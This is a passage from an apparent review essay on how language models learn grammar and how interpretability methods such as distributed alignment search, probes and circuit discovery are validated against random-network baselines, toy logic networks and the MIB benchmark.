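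Neither a bias toward low sensitivity nor a bias toward locality explains why networks learned hierarchical agreement. Agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun are about equally insensitive to changes in the input, since each depends on the number of one noun. Locality, if anything, favours the nearest noun, which is the wrong choice. The overall simplicity of the grammar, proposed by Ahuja and colleagues, is a better explanation.

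### Training on as much text as a child hears

In the BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues began in 2023, researchers train models on about 100 million words, an estimate of what an English-speaking child has encountered by the age of 12. The corpus includes speech to children, conversations, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. A smaller version has 10 million words, which corresponds to ages two to five. By comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens.

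Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, used a BabyLM model to find out when a mechanism for filler-gap sentences develops. They examined 19 checkpoints from the first 100 million tokens of training. In each, they used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carried information about the filler, both for questions such as "What did the doctor do?" and for much rarer sentences such as "Actually, the book the author read".

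Changing the activations along this direction had a maximum effect on questions, measured as a log odds-ratio, of about 0.8 after one million tokens and 10.6 after 100 million. Across the tests, the maximum was typically around 3 at 10 million tokens and passed 8 only after about 50 million. At 100 million, directions learned from one construction also worked on the other, though less well, with an effect of 7.8 from the rare construction to questions and 6.2 from questions to the rare construction. Desai and Nair had expected questions, the more common construction, to transfer better. The difference disappeared with further training.

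A shared filler-gap mechanism therefore doesn't require web-scale training data, but the network needs more data than a child does. Some studies find that children are sensitive to filler-gap sentences at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that people probably have biases specific to language that the model lacks. The comparison is rough, because a log odds-ratio and an infant's behaviour are not on the same scale, and children also learn from what they see and from other people.

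The timing within the model is also uncertain. The score can't be high until the model strongly prefers different next words after the two kinds of sentence, so part of the rise may reflect more confident predictions rather than a new mechanism. Distributed alignment search can also find effects in networks with random weights, which makes the middling scores hard to interpret. The low score after one million tokens suggests that the method alone didn't produce the later scores.

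### From small networks to frontier models

Nobody can repeat these experiments on a frontier model by training it from scratch many times. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, instead took models that had already had ordinary training and trained them further on impossible languages. The table gives the percentage by which each model's perplexity exceeded its perplexity on the matching version of English:

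| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Order set by sentence length | 58.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Reversed after a random point | 9.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which lets them learn any language that preserves the meaning. But most of the fall is between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which has about four times as many weights and was trained on thousands of times as much text. The Qwen models had already been trained on English, so they may only have had to learn how the altered text corresponds to it. The experiment is good evidence that large trained models are flexible, but weak evidence about their biases before training.

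The preference for hierarchical rules is more likely to carry over to frontier models, because they also start by learning to predict every token of their text. It probably matters less for common constructions, since web text contains many questions like the one about the walrus that doesn't sing, but it could matter more for rare ones, where even an enormous corpus may be consistent with two rules.

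The amounts of data in these experiments don't apply to larger networks. Knowing that a network of BabyLM size needs 50 million tokens to develop a mechanism is little help in predicting when a much larger one would develop it, or whether the larger one would use the same attention heads.

These experiments also leave out the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so they can't explain the gains in reasoning and long dialogue that Futrell and Mahowald attribute to it. It is an open question whether later training also changes a model's grammar. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, changing the training objective was enough to change which rule a network learned. But those networks started from random weights, while a chatbot's later training starts from a model that has already learned the language.

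## Whether interpretability results count as explanations

Distributed alignment search can find effects in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore have to test their methods of explanation as well as their models. One way is to try a method on a system they already understand and see whether it gives the right answer.

### A chip that engineers understand

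In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in which the chip started up one of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. A good method should lead towards this account.

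Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, so a careless researcher might report having found a "Donkey Kong transistor". But the transistors all do simple things, such as helping to add, which only some games may need as they start up.

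Recording the chip's activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. When they reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, some of these closely matched its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information, and probes have the same limitation.

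The experiment with disabled transistors is more worrying for interpretability, because it was a causal test and still suggested the wrong explanation. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, since a game uses many at once. They also suggest that a researcher who understood binary numbers well and could control the inputs might find an adder by looking for one.

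This supports using linguistic theory to study language models. A minimal pair isolates one grammatical difference, and researchers know from the theory what to look for. But binary arithmetic is the right theory of the chip because engineers designed the chip to use it, and nobody designed grammar into a language model.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places respond at random and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass.

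*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It collects examples from most methods in use, including sparse autoencoders that found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on random networks of the same design. If the analysis of the real model gets some score, and *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well, the *p*-value is

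(1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 random networks, the result is about 0.01 if none matches the real model and 0.31 if 30 do. Unlike this test, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomised the labels, not the network.

The test changes some familiar results. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on random networks. Only BERT's middle layers passed the test for parts of speech. The other layers may still contain the information, because the vectors for individual words already carry much of it and random layers preserve it. A comparison with guessing therefore gives the trained layers credit for what was in the input.

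A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. The figure fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. The difference was clear by the last layers, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

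Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that training made a difference, but not that the researchers have described the difference correctly. The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires researchers to make three choices openly: the questions *q* that the explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. An explanation *e* then has an average error of

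*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*).

For agreement, each question could be which verb the model will prefer after a particular swap of activations. If the rule "the verb agrees with the subject" correctly predicts the results of 92 out of 100 swaps, its error is 0.08. The researchers should also report how much this error varies with the choice of sentences and the method's settings, and whether a different rule predicts the results equally well. Much of this is ordinary statistics. The most demanding requirement is to consider rival rules, because there may be many. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses rather than test them.

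### Several explanations that fit perfectly

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out. A network with two internal parts is enough to show how this can fail. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Parts *A* and *B* each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. To test whether a circuit explains the network, researchers set everything outside it to 0 and see whether the output stays the same. They can also force a part to take a particular value:

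| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with *B* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which contains both parts. Forcing each part to 1 identifies the correct circuit, but only because we knew which parts to force. Language models have similar backups. Researchers have disabled components that seemed important and seen little change in behaviour, because other components compensated.

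Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system could compute this by working out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combining the answers. Or it could check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

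Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations. Both passed perfectly in the same network, each in several places. The researchers then looked for circuits that computed the right answer on their own, and interpreted those circuits afterward. Many circuits worked perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

A perfect score on a causal test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. It is hard to know how far this applies to language models. Researchers have few chances to tell two algorithms apart in a network with four possible inputs, but they can test a language model on as many English sentences as they like. However, a large network can contain more duplicate mechanisms, and extra sentences can't separate two accounts that pass every possible swap.

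### What a benchmark measures

Researchers have usually evaluated each new method differently, which makes methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with common tasks, models and scores. The tasks are doing simple arithmetic, answering two kinds of multiple-choice question, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

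One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. It gives everything outside a circuit the activations from a different prompt and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

(*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>),

where *m* is the difference between the scores of two answers, and the empty circuit has all its activations replaced. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 5 points, the empty circuit favours the other answer by 3, and the circuit favours "Mary" by 3. Its faithfulness is then (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75.

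A larger circuit will usually do better, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then compute two summary scores, because researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims. The first score is better for circuits that do the task well, and the second is better for circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. A circuit that leaves out parts that push the model towards wrong answers may outperform the whole model, which improves the first score and worsens the second. The researchers also trained a model to contain a circuit they had specified, so that they could check which of its connections each method found.

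The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the individual numbers in the model's vectors. This gives some support to starting with a hypothesis. However, the comparison favours methods that do so, because only distributed alignment search trains on examples of the variable it has to find.

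Mueller and colleagues regard the clear differences between methods as evidence of progress in the field. That seems fair when the task is to locate something in a model. But someone still has to interpret a faithful circuit, and the small logic networks show that more than one account can score highly.

### From one model to another

A correct explanation of GPT-2 may be true only of GPT-2. Psychologists study a sample of people to draw conclusions about people in general, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. It also isn't obvious what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so the third head in one model doesn't correspond to the third head in another.

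Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests several ways attention heads in different models could correspond. They could do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to similar components or have similar weights. Trott tested two of these, depth and timing, on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs with different random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia.

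The timing was consistent. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after about two billion tokens of training, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the runs. In larger models, it appeared somewhat earlier and was stronger. The depth of these heads varied much more, especially between model sizes. A researcher could therefore expect to find such a head in another Pythia model, but not necessarily in the same layer.

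These models were very similar, with related designs and the same training data. Trott also chose an easy case, since attending to the previous token is simple, obviously useful for prediction, and defined by the tokens themselves rather than by a human concept. Mechanisms for grammar may be less uniform. Kumon and Yanaka found shared filler-gap mechanisms in both Pythia and Gemma models, so some recur. But the networks that Li and colleagues trained to track rearranged objects learned different procedures even when only the order of their training data differed.

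### What kind of explanation researchers want

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers have unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation, and that philosophers of science can help. In their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts and their activities, and shows how their organisation produces a phenomenon. "Models prefer plural verbs after plural subjects" only describes a regularity. To explain it, researchers would have to identify the attention heads that carry the subject's number forward and the later layers that use it to choose the verb. Knowing this should also tell them what to change to get a different verb.

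Williams and colleagues draw two lessons for interpretability. One is that studying behaviour is part of looking for mechanisms, because behaviour shows what needs explaining and where a system fails. On this view, GPT-4's strange errors with ciphers are useful evidence about its internals, even though McCoy and colleagues did not examine them directly.

The other lesson is that a network may have no single correct division into parts. Biologists explain some things by neurons firing, and explain the firing by channels opening and closing in the neuron's membrane, and neither level is the only correct one. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several, researchers tend to worry about which set of features is right. Williams and colleagues suggest asking instead which set is more useful for a given purpose, such as controlling the output or detecting deception.

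This is a good answer to the worry about splitting, but it doesn't help with the "exclusive or" network. The rival accounts of that network were at the same level and served the same purpose, but they gave conflicting descriptions of what it did.

Causal abstraction defines more exactly what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers first specify how the network's activations translate into the algorithm's variables. They then change the activations, let the network finish and see which verb it prefers. They also translate the same change into the algorithm's terms, such as "the subject is now plural", and apply the algorithm's rule. If the network and the algorithm always produce the same verb, the algorithm is a correct simplification of the network. In practice, researchers report how often the two agree for a sample of activation swaps.

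The definition allows explanations at several levels, since a detailed simplification of a network and a coarser one can both be correct. Its weakness is that a sufficiently complicated translation can make almost any algorithm fit the network, as Sutter and colleagues proved.

### Whether there is a short explanation to find

Some AI researchers doubt that large models have good explanations that people could follow. Futrell and Mahowald quote Hinton's argument about recognising pedestrians, and a similar one by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), who think it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. Futrell and Mahowald think this doubt is partly to blame for the distance between people who build language models and those who study language and the mind.

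The pessimists have a strong case about whole models. As Lillicrap and Kording argued, a whole model contains too many facts for any short summary. People also seem able to picture only a few interacting parts at once, so a complete and accurate account of a model could be too complex for anyone to use.

Size alone doesn't determine whether people can understand a system, though. The simulation of the 6502 produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, but students still learn how the chip works because its designers built it from modules with separate jobs. Training a language model doesn't necessarily produce such modules, so researchers have to check whether it did. The findings about language neurons and filler-gap heads suggest that it sometimes does, at least roughly.

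One reply to the pessimists is to settle for partial explanations, such as explaining agreement without explaining everything else a model does. This works only where a behaviour has a simple description at some level, as English agreement does. Hendrycks and Hiscott also call mechanistic interpretability reductionist, meaning that it tries to understand a complex system through its smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reject this, because a mechanism can be made of large components as well as of neurons.

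Another reply is to judge explanations by their usefulness. If an explanation predicts what a model will do in new situations, or lets people change what it does, it may not matter whether it is the only true one. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to handle rival explanations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts a version of it. The paper adds that researchers still need to compare a useful tool against random networks and measure uncertainty.

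Control is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an intervention can also appear to confirm a false rule, as it did with Sutter and colleagues' rule about gender. Successful prediction is more convincing, particularly when nobody would have expected the result without the explanation. Predictions also make an explanation easier to refute, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that recent critics want the field to adopt this as one of its standards.

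### Algorithms or shades of grey

In *Keeping It Real* (2026), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Millière argues that researchers can aim for more than useful descriptions. Futrell and Mahowald call linguistic structure a real pattern in what models do. Millière objects that many stable statistical regularities are real patterns in this sense, while linguistic theories traditionally describe something more specific: how a system builds and transforms structures step by step. He thinks language models carry out particular algorithms for linguistic tasks, and that researchers can use causal abstraction to identify them.

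Millière also holds that an algorithm is an abstract procedure that quite different machinery could carry out, not just a list of the parts in a circuit and how they interact. If a model used a procedure from linguistic theory, this would suggest that the procedure is a good solution to a hard problem. If it used a different one, linguists might have to reconsider what people do.

That last step is open to question. If Chomsky's grammar is a theory at the computational level, as Marr thought, a model could conform to the grammar while using an unexpected algorithm. The discovery would then count against a theory of sentence processing but not against the grammar.

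Millière also answers the objection about complicated translations. Following Geiger, Harding and Icard, he proposes that researchers allow only fairly simple translations and require the algorithm to predict the effects of new kinds of intervention and input. The second requirement is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how models store information.

Futrell and Mahowald welcome this programme, but because models spread their computations over many parts, they don't expect anyone to find something that is obviously a textbook linguistic algorithm. They expect more modest results, such as evidence that related constructions share part of a mechanism, and think linguists may have to accept "shades of gray". They point out that many of the brain's computations are also approximate, and that a critic who demanded a circuit that carried out a grammatical rule exactly would not find one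 there either.

The filler-gap experiments look more like what Futrell and Mahowald expect, since the effect of the shared mechanism seems to vary with details such as the number of clauses. Millière could reply that the model's algorithm takes these details into account, and researchers could then test a more complicated algorithm that includes them. But each added condition makes the algorithm longer, and with enough conditions it would be no easier to understand than the network.
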